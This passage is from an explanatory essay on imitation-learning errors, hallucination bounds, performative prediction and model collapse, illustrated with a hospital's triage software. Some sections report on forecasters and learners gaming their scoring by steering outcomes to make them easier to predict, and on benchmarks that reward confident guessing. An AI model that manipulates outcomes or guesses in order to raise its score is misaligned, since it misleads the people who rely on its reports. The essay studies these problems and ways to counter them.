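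Jiang and colleagues also developed an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor from order H to order √H, or lower if the model has very few parameters. It does this by reducing the influence of the few sequences that the model cannot explain. For 10,000 tokens, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants. They proved that no efficient algorithm can improve on √H for models of every size.

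Both results concern binary tokens and models that are linear in fixed features, with parameters and features bounded in size. They require the algorithm to return a single model from this class. The lower bound also relies on the standard but unproved assumption that efficient algorithms, even randomised ones, cannot solve every problem in NP. It is not known whether an algorithm could do better by returning something outside the class.

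No one has shown that large language models come close to these worst cases. A larger model can usually get closer to the truth, which reduces the error that C multiplies, even if C stays the same.

### What interaction adds

An imitator that cannot match its demonstrator has to make some mistakes, and recordings of good behaviour do not show which ones do the most harm. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that the imitator has to find out by trying things in its environment. If the hospital's software cannot judge breathing, it will call too many doctors or too few, and it can learn which is worse only from the consequences.

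Their method alternates between finding the reward function under which the demonstrator most outscores the imitator and using reinforcement learning to raise the imitator's score on that reward. Practice runs start from situations in the demonstrations to reduce the exploration needed. They prove that this avoids the T² growth if the class always contains a model close to the best local improvement in those situations, whatever the reward.

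Starting from the demonstrator's situations can also waste effort. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting points from other data, such as imperfect attempts, that cover what the best achievable imitator would do.

This is a real gain, but it brings back an explicit reward, which the system can game.

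DAgger uses no such reward, but it cannot give the imitator information the imitator cannot observe. *VLX-Go* (2026) used it to improve a robot that follows people. A controller that knew everyone's exact position succeeded in 86.74% of episodes on one task and 84.92% on another. After DAgger, the robot's success rates were still 28.5 and 24.0 percentage points lower. Missing information probably explains part of that gap, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the model's other limits.

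### Measuring it

Developers of self-driving cars distinguish open-loop tests, which compare a system's choices with recorded driving, from closed-loop tests, in which the system drives and its choices affect what happens next. The supplier's 0.2% is an open-loop figure. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports earlier findings that the usual open-loop measures, which compare planned and recorded paths, do not predict closed-loop performance. Causal confusion is another reason for the mismatch, as with the imitators that drove worse despite predicting the driver better.

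*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that open-loop scores that include safety checks tend to follow closed-loop results more closely than path comparisons do, but still sometimes rank systems in the wrong order.

A low held-out error can also mislead when systems amplify errors by different amounts. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, studied robots whose motors are driven by a feedback controller. The paper's bound on failures depends on the held-out loss multiplied by the controller's amplification, plus a term for limited data. Ignoring that term, a robot with half the loss of another but three times the amplification has a higher bound on failures.

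The hospital can begin with figures the supplier already has. A disagreement rate of 0.2% per step means an average of 0.1 disagreements per 50-step case. If the disagreements are concentrated in a few cases that go wrong at every step, only one case in 500 contains any, but if they are scattered, nearly one in ten does. The supplier should also be able to give the rate for the opening steps, where a mistake can affect the most conversation.

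After that, the software has to lead conversations itself. Actors could play patients while nurses mark every step they would not have taken. If the nurses object to 1% of steps, that averages half a wrong step per case, five times the rate expected from the held-out figure. Testers could also insert a wrong reply and let the software continue, to see whether it recovers. They could then give a nurse the same conversation from the wrong reply onwards and count the steps needed to repair the damage, which would give an estimate of u. If the software often fails to recover but nurses can, it may be enough for the software to stop and hand unfamiliar cases to a nurse. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops this approach for imitators. If the nurses cannot repair the damage either, the hospital has to prevent that mistake from happening even once.

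## How often a predictor must be wrong

Errors can grow only after a first one, and even an excellent predictor often makes that first error on some questions. This is because it is trained to predict what a person would probably write next, which can be false.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, because the person typing knows what happened and can choose another word. A model that uses the same probabilities to write such reports from scratch will make up the people, restaurants and lunches, and nearly all of its reports will be false.

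### Copying people's mistakes

The simplest reason for a predictor to be wrong is that the people it predicts are wrong. Suppose 70% of the nurses who answered a question about back pain recommended bed rest, which doctors once advised and now discourage, and 30% told the patient to keep moving. The predictor's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives bed rest a probability of 0.7. If it gave the right advice a probability of 0.99, its loss would be 3.23, so training moves it away from the right advice. If the supplier then sets it to always give the most likely answer, it will recommend bed rest to every patient and be wrong more often than the nurses were.

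More data of the same kind would only increase the software's confidence in the 70% figure. Researchers call such errors imitative falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models reproduce errors from their training text, and that later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That later training requires somebody to identify the right answers, which training on the imitation loss does not.

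### Facts that appear once

Even a model trained only on true statements will sometimes hallucinate, meaning that it produces a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on how often this happens.

The limit depends on how much the training data leave out. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears in none of the others is the share of examples whose fact occurs exactly once. This share, the singleton rate, is therefore a good estimate, known as the Good–Turing estimate, of how often a new example would contain a fact absent from the training data.

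The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Kalai and Vempala extend this to language models by grouping the statements that a model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, for each group, that probability equals the average frequency of the group's statements in the source of the training data.

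If 20% of fresh examples would contain new facts, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. For arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate, nothing in the data separates the unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With n training examples, F true facts and H possible falsehoods of the same type, the simplest form of the result holds with probability at least 99%:

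hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the documents are drawn independently from one source, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It does not apply to systematic facts such as sums, which a model can work out from a rule.

The third term makes this version useless for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so 300 · F/H is 0.82, and the bound falls below zero for any singleton rate under 82%. A later proof removed this weakness.

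### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared writing true statements with the easier-sounding task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are real training text, all of it valid, and half are errors chosen at random from E possible ones. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if its own probability of writing that statement is above 1/E. Let m be the share of the test it gets wrong, and V the number of valid statements. Then

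error rate when writing ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the model and the training source in the total probability of the statements the model labels valid.

The factor of 2 applies to both kinds of mistake. If the model accepts a false statement, it writes that statement with probability above 1/E, while the test includes it with probability 1/(2E), so the error is at least twice as common in the model's writing. If the model rejects valid statements, they are twice as common in real text as in the test, because only half of the test is real text. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as real text does. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that total, since there are V of them with probability at most 1/E each, and the rest goes to errors.

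On birthdays the model has never seen, no classifier can do better than a coin toss. Twice 50% is 100%, so the whole of the missing share turns into errors. Kalai and colleagues derive a bound for a model trained on N examples, where each question has one correct answer and E wrong ones:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. With only a million examples, the bound is 7.7%. With more data it approaches about 19.5% rather than 20%, because the second term does not shrink. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would be wrong at most 20.1% of the time with 100 million examples, so the bound is nearly exact in this idealised setting.

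The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions eight celebrities ten times each and 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The error rate applies when users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who ask mainly about obscure people will see more errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, all wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these capitals appear many times in the training data.

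The theory explains made-up references to books and articles less well. Most publications appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The same inequality covers these errors, because a model that represents something badly also fails the recognition test. For example, an older model that predicts each word from the previous two makes the same prediction after "out of" whether the sentence needs "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common.

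### Saying "I don't know"

Kalai and Vempala's theorem rules out a model that is calibrated, answers as often as its training text does and is still right about facts it has not seen. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the theorem cannot mean that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this, although their title suggests otherwise.

Ordinary prediction training produces calibration almost automatically. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements it treats as likely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest would lower the loss. At a minimum of the loss, no such change can lower it further, so δ is close to zero. Reinforcement learning can change this. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

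Adding examples of people admitting ignorance does not solve the problem either, because an imitator learns to abstain as often as the writers of its training text did. The writer of an obituary knows the date of birth and states it confidently, and a model that has never seen the date copies that confidence. On an unseen question, the algorithm that nearly meets the lower limit abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random.

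This counts against the supplier's sales pitch. The limit applies most directly to a model that has only been fitted to text. Avoiding it requires further training or added rules that make the system abstain when it lacks the information, whatever a nurse would have said.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that if true statements are rare and all unseen ones are equally likely to be true, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model still produces new statements. Under those assumptions, the only safe outputs are statements from the training data, including "I don't know" if the data contain it.

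The assumption about unseen statements is the easiest to dispute. A chemist can tell that some untested compounds are more promising than others, and a model might be able to as well. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If a share γ of the model's frontier statements are true on average, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood there, which is one at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and training sets with more one-off facts led to more correct new proposals. So the same tendency to go beyond the data that produces false birthdays can also produce discoveries. Whether that is a good trade depends on the subject, and it is a poor one when a hospital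 needs a pharmacy's actual opening time.

### Grading that favours guessing

Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, errors persist in finished products. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

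Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of getting each of the others right. At one point per correct answer, it scores 60 if it abstains on the other 40 and 64 on average if it guesses. If each wrong answer loses three points, guessing scores −44 on average and abstaining still scores 60. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, so a three-point penalty sets the threshold at 75%. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

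They then tried a simple way of reducing errors, in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure. The error rates below are the published scores without a penalty minus those with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
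| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 percentage points and correct answers by seven. Most users would probably want that trade, but a team that picks models by accuracy would reject it. This is the selection among finished models described earlier, with a benchmark as the reward, and it can favour guessing even if no training step does.

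Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did so, the check improved the score of all four models at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty, the models used the check to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better to abstain every time. In a hospital, the harm from a wrong answer about medicine may well be more than three times the benefit of a right one.

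### What happened when researchers varied the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models, where they could control how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could rise more slowly than the singleton rate.

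Next they fine-tuned language models on invented biographies. In one run with T5-Small and a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The theory allows this, since a less calibrated model can hallucinate less. The model's accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

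In two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but late repetition increased it, and the theory does not explain why timing mattered. Miao and Kearns also found that the relationship varied between models and datasets, so they use the bound to predict the direction of change, not the error rate. A model may also bring up the repeated facts too often, which would be a problem if one of them were a patient's diagnosis.

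### A ceiling set by missing information

Singletons concern facts that a model never learned properly. A model can also be wrong because its input does not contain what it needs. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for this case. Let X be the input and Y the target output, such as the reply a nurse would have sent. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information I(X;Y), and the ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the input removes:

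R\* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

A model sees only X, so its output cannot carry more information about Y than X does. This holds for a model of any size with any amount of training. The gap below 1 has two parts:

1 − R\* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable part, δ_r, comes from information that exists and somebody could supply, such as a test result. The other part, δ_u, comes from ambiguity that no further information would resolve.

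In a hypothetical example, a nurse makes three independent choices in each reply: which of two clinics to send the patient to, whether to call the visit urgent, and whether to open with "Hello" or "Dear". Both options in each choice are equally common, so each choice has one bit of uncertainty and H(Y) = 3 bits. The message always makes the clinic clear. It indicates the right urgency 89% of the time, which leaves half a bit of uncertainty. A blood-pressure reading would remove that uncertainty, but the software does not receive it. The greeting depends only on the nurse's whim.

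| | Uncertainty | Removed by the message | Resolvable gap | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgency | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Greeting | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 bits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

R\* is 1.5/3, or 0.5. Sending the reading to the software would raise it to 2/3, or 0.67, and nothing could raise it further.

Yet with the reading, the software could choose the right clinic and urgency for every patient. The ceiling stays below 1 only because the software cannot predict the greeting, and either greeting is fine. If we treat replies that differ only in their greeting as the same, H(Y) falls to 2, and R\* is 0.75 without the reading and 1 with it. Majumdar makes the same point about computer code, where many programs meet one specification. We have to decide which differences between answers matter before we count a low R\* against a system.

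R\* also differs from the percentage of correct answers. When R\* is 0.75, the software in this example is right about both clinic and urgency 89% of the time. R\* measures agreement with whatever target the designers chose. If every nurse gave the same outdated advice in response to the same message, R\* would be 1, and a model that reached it would be wrong every time.

Majumdar looks for signs of such ceilings in benchmark results. The best models are close to perfect on mathematics tests where scores have stopped rising, while scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum. That fits the theory, but writing tests also depend on graders who disagree, so the plateau may reflect the grading as much as the models.

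### Minimum error rates and the hospital's question

These results all set a minimum on how often a system will be wrong, or a maximum on how well it can agree with its target. The hospital needs a guarantee that errors will stay below some level, which a low minimum does not provide. The singleton theorem puts no useful lower limit on errors about references to articles, yet models have invented many such references. There is a near-exact upper limit on errors about birthdays, but it applies to an algorithm that memorises every answer perfectly, and no one has shown that a commercial model does this.

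Measured rates come closer to what the hospital wants, but they depend heavily on the questions and on the definition of an error. Live in the Future, a website, reported in 2026 that the testing company Artificial Analysis had recorded 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience. These figures are consistent if the model answered 86% of the remaining 43% of questions wrongly and abstained on the rest. It would then have been wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on 6%. That error rate is in the same range as the SimpleQA results above, which Kalai and colleagues published in April 2026 for models from 2025. Neither set of figures covers the newest models, and everyday questions may be much easier.

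A minimum error rate can still show that a claim is implausible. Suppose 5% of the nurses' replies stated a fact that appears only once in the records, such as which pharmacy in a village opens on Sundays. If the software never looks anything up and abstains only as often as the nurses did, it should get such facts wrong in roughly 5% of its replies. The supplier's figure of 0.2% would be hard to believe, unless its test counted any reply that named a pharmacy as agreeing with the nurse. Connecting the software to a current list of pharmacies would remove most of these errors. For questions the list does not cover, the hospital should ask how often the software abstains and how often it is wrong when it answers.

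## Predictions that change what they predict

Some predictions affect the events they are about. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites the example of a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The data supported this because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the prediction and treated them less aggressively, it would remove the care that had kept their risk low.

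Researchers call a prediction performative when its publication or use changes the probability of what it predicts. This can make even a careful forecast wrong. It also lets a system scored only on accuracy improve its score by making events easier to predict.

### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose the hospital also buys software that forecasts what share of patients will miss their appointments, and overbooks its clinics to match. Overbooking makes waits longer, so more patients stay away. If the forecast is p, the true no-show rate becomes

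f(p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people act on it. Here that requires p = 0.1 + 0.7p, so p = 1/3.

Now score the forecast by its squared distance from what each patient does, counting a missed appointment as 1 and a kept one as 0. If the true rate is q, the expected error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's mistake. The second is due to chance and is largest when q is one half.

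| Forecast | True rate | Mistake | Chance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The only correct forecast of the three has the highest error. A forecast of 0 is false, since 10% of patients will still miss their appointments, but it has the lowest error because it makes attendance more predictable.

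In this case the false forecast also reduces missed appointments, but only by luck. If the true rate were 0.2 + 0.7p, where p is the forecast, the self-consistent forecast would be 2/3, but forecasting that every patient will stay away would give the lowest error. The hospital would then overbook so heavily that 90% of patients stayed away.

Log loss, which language models use, has the same problem. With the original true rate of 0.1 + 0.7p, log loss is lowest at a forecast of about 4%, which makes the true rate about 13%.

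### No scoring rule fixes this in general

Squared error and log loss are both proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the event. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper rule can fail when forecasts affect the outcome. For any forecast that gives every outcome some probability, events can respond to forecasts in a way that makes it the only self-consistent one (the only one that matches the probabilities it brings about), yet gives a different report a better score. They also proved that such cases are typical. If the rule and the response are both smooth, and the response is drawn at random from a broad enough family,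 the probability that the best report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports that rule some outcome out.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects events. For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring report satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ (slope of f) · |p − ½|

Suppose the self-consistent no-show rate is still 1/3 but the slope is 0.2 instead of 0.7. The best-scoring report is then 27.8%, and the true rate is 32.2%. The gap of 4.4 percentage points equals the bound.

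In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.100 between the reported and true probabilities. An error of seven percentage points on each of two outcomes would give about that distance. The simulated forecasts probably had more influence than most real ones, so the figure is only a rough guide.

With two outcomes, a rule can be designed to make the gap as small as the designer likes, but it has to penalise the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can make the gap arbitrarily small with three outcomes.

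Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers adding audits that penalise misreporting. In the no-show example, a penalty of five times the squared distance from 1/3 would move the best report from 0 to about 31%. But to apply that penalty, an auditor would already have to know that 1/3 is the right forecast. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how an audit could penalise an algorithm.

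### Training that settles on a self-consistent forecast

Ordinary training would not produce the false forecast, because it fits the model to existing records. If a third of the patients in those records missed their appointments, training would produce a forecast of 1/3, which has an error of 0.222, rather than a forecast of 0, which has an error of 0.333.

If the hospital starts with a forecast of 10% and retrains on each month's results, the forecasts will be 10%, 17%, 22%, 25% and so on. The distance from 1/3 shrinks by 30% each month. Each update sets the forecast to the latest no-show rate and does not account for how the new forecast will change that rate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent also leads to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little influence.

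But there may be several self-consistent forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run, given a forecast p, is

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts for the bank are 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated retraining moves any forecast below 60% to 10% and any forecast above 60% to 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so they can't be ranked by accuracy. Whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the first forecast, which may have been arbitrary.

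### When selection reveals the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms exploit their influence on their own future inputs. They call an incentive hidden if a learner does not respond to it, and they built small tests in which changing the training method could reveal it.

In the first test, a model predicted two random numbers that were each zero on average. Predicting zero for both gave the lowest immediate error. But predicting above 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which lowered later errors. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

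The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters all the learners' training settings. With large populations, the learners often traded immediate accuracy for easier predictions later. The loss was unchanged, but selection now favoured learners that had made their later predictions easier.

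A second test used an explicit reward. At each step the agent could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 immediately and raised it by 1 at the next step. Its designers set it to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation, and so did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without any population. In three of five Q-learning runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimates came mostly from the rewards for cooperating after cooperation (0) and defecting after defection (−0.5), which made cooperation look at least as good as defection.

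Their third experiment simulated a news service whose model predicted what each user would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected whether similar users came back. Population-based training, which selected models for accuracy, improved the predictions but also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Among equally accurate models, those trained this way caused more change than those trained ordinarily only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so the experiment shows that selection can increase that change but not how much real services change people.

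A hospital would create the same pressure if it tried several forecasting models, each in its own clinic, and kept the one with the lowest error. A model that always forecasts 0 would have an error of 0.100, so it would beat a model that correctly forecasts 1/3, which would have an error of 0.222. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's influence benefited another. This brought the results of the first two tests close to normal, although up to 20% of actions were still cooperative in one setting with ten learners. It did not work in the news simulation.

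### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is a system that only answers questions. With some small probability, the designers hide its answer from everyone, wait for the outcome and score the answer automatically. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets no score. The reward is

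R = I · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is what actually happens and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if someone reads it. The oracle cannot raise its score by influencing readers, because it gets a score only when there are none.

Suppose the hospital does not overbook when it has no forecast. Then 10% of patients miss their appointments on those days, and the oracle learns to report 10%. On other days the hospital reads the forecast and overbooks slightly, so 17% miss their appointments. The forecast is therefore accurate only for days when the hospital does not see it.

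Armstrong and O'Rorke saw the same gap when they trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that were kept hidden. For example, a company that would have earned 10 without a published forecast earned 13 once its forecast of 10 was published.

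The method also needs real cases in which the forecast is hidden. If the hospital hid one daily forecast in 100, it could score the oracle only three or four times a year. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. The hospital also could not ask a second oracle on days when the forecast is hidden, because the second answer might influence the outcome.

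People often want a warning to forecast what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future danger should ideally prove false because people prevented the danger. It also describes a variant in which the hidden cases occur only inside the system's planning model. This avoids withholding real answers, but the forecasts then depend on how good that model is.

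### Making forecasters compete

The hospital could instead ask for a forecast of the no-show rate at each level of overbooking and then choose a level. This removes the circularity, since each forecast assumes a fixed level of overbooking. But the forecaster can now gain by influencing which level the hospital chooses.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example with two actions, which we can think of as medical treatments. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%. A forecaster predicts each treatment's success rate, and a hospital chooses the one with the higher prediction. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, the hospital chooses A and the expected score is log 0.5, or −0.693. If it falsely reports 20% for A, the hospital chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.562, because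 B's result is easier to predict.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. An easier question then raises every forecaster's score equally before the subtraction, so none of them benefits.

Suppose two forecasters both report 20% for A and 25% for B. The hospital chooses B, and each forecaster scores 0 after the subtraction. Now suppose one of them changes its forecast for A to the true figure, 50%. If the hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment, it will choose A. Before the subtraction, the honest forecaster expects to score −0.693 and the other −0.916. The honest one therefore expects to gain 0.223 after the subtraction, which makes the shared false forecast unstable.

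Hudson proved that with this decision rule, every equilibrium leads to the best action and truthful forecasts about it. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The setup also gives them only a weak reason to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, because those forecasts are never scored.

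In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained on their own accuracy became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse overall, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Models trained with joint scoring became more accurate on both measures, and the simulated user did better. Joint scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned to do it. No one has yet shown that this works with real decisions, where forecasters have different information and the possible actions are harder to list.

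### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. Heitzig's worry is that when several answers are self-consistent, a capable system could choose among them to bring about outcomes it favours. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves the oracle no choice.

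The oracle's answer must be a set containing exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted any part of it and acted on it. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest. To find it, one starts with the probability that would result if the oracle gave no answer, adds the probability that would result if it announced that value, and continues until no new values appear.

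The answer runs from the rate with no forecast to the self-consistent value that repeated asking would reach, provided that the answer has to be an interval, higher forecasts never lower the true probability, and the reaction to an announced range never falls outside the reactions to the values in it. In the no-show example, the range is 10% to 33%.

The answer can be less helpful when several values are self-consistent. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if she were given them. If she would have a 40% chance without a forecast, the smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%. A variant that must include every self-consistent value gives the interval from 10% to 90%, which is of very little use to her.

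The oracle must also estimate how people would react to many announcements it never makes. Only its estimate for the announcement it does make can be compared with a real outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to train the others.

### Models trained on model output

A second feedback loop begins when a model's outputs become training data for later models. This loop can do harm by making the data worse, even if no model gains from it and every model is trained only to fit the data. Human writing about AI systems can also shape later models.

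*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the decline that results when models are trained on data generated by earlier models. Rare things disappear first. If one text in 1,000 describes an unusual illness, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model that exactly fits a sample without the illness will never mention it, so the illness will also be missing from the data it generates for the next model. After enough rounds of sampling and exact fitting, every text will be the same.

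In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote continuations of passages from that text, and these continuations became the training data for the next version, and so on. The researchers measured each version's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) on real text. When later versions trained on no original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

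Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. These are the losses of a GPT-2 model with nine million parameters on held-out stories:

| Data used | First round | Fourth round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
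| Latest model's output only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, but with more output each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not reported |
| Original data plus all later output | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not reported |

The middle row shows that having more data explains only part of the difference. How the models generate text also matters. When they stuck more closely to likely words, the loss with replacement reached 9.85 by the tenth round, while accumulation still gave 1.75 in the fourth. (The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment did not involve human text.)

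A simple linear model explains the result. If each round replaces the data, each adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the error is n times what it was after the first. If data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the data and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

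Researchers disagree about whether this prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, a stricter test. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its data grow.

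Accumulation also did not fully stabilise every system. In a test on images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error still rose slowly and that details such as glasses became rarer. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes an argument that accumulation only delays collapse and that each round may need fresh real data. The evidence is strong that keeping real data prevents the rapid decline seen with replacement, but it does not show that synthetic data are harmless.

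Developers can also try to filter out synthetic text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes watermarks, hidden patterns that let developers recognise a model's output. Watermarks work only for models whose makers add them.

The hospital's supplier can avoid most of this problem by keeping the million nurse-led cases and labelling every software-led conversation. It should also keep collecting some cases that nurses handle without the software, because medical advice changes and the original records cannot show how nurses would respond to a new illness.

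## What training examples teach beyond their content

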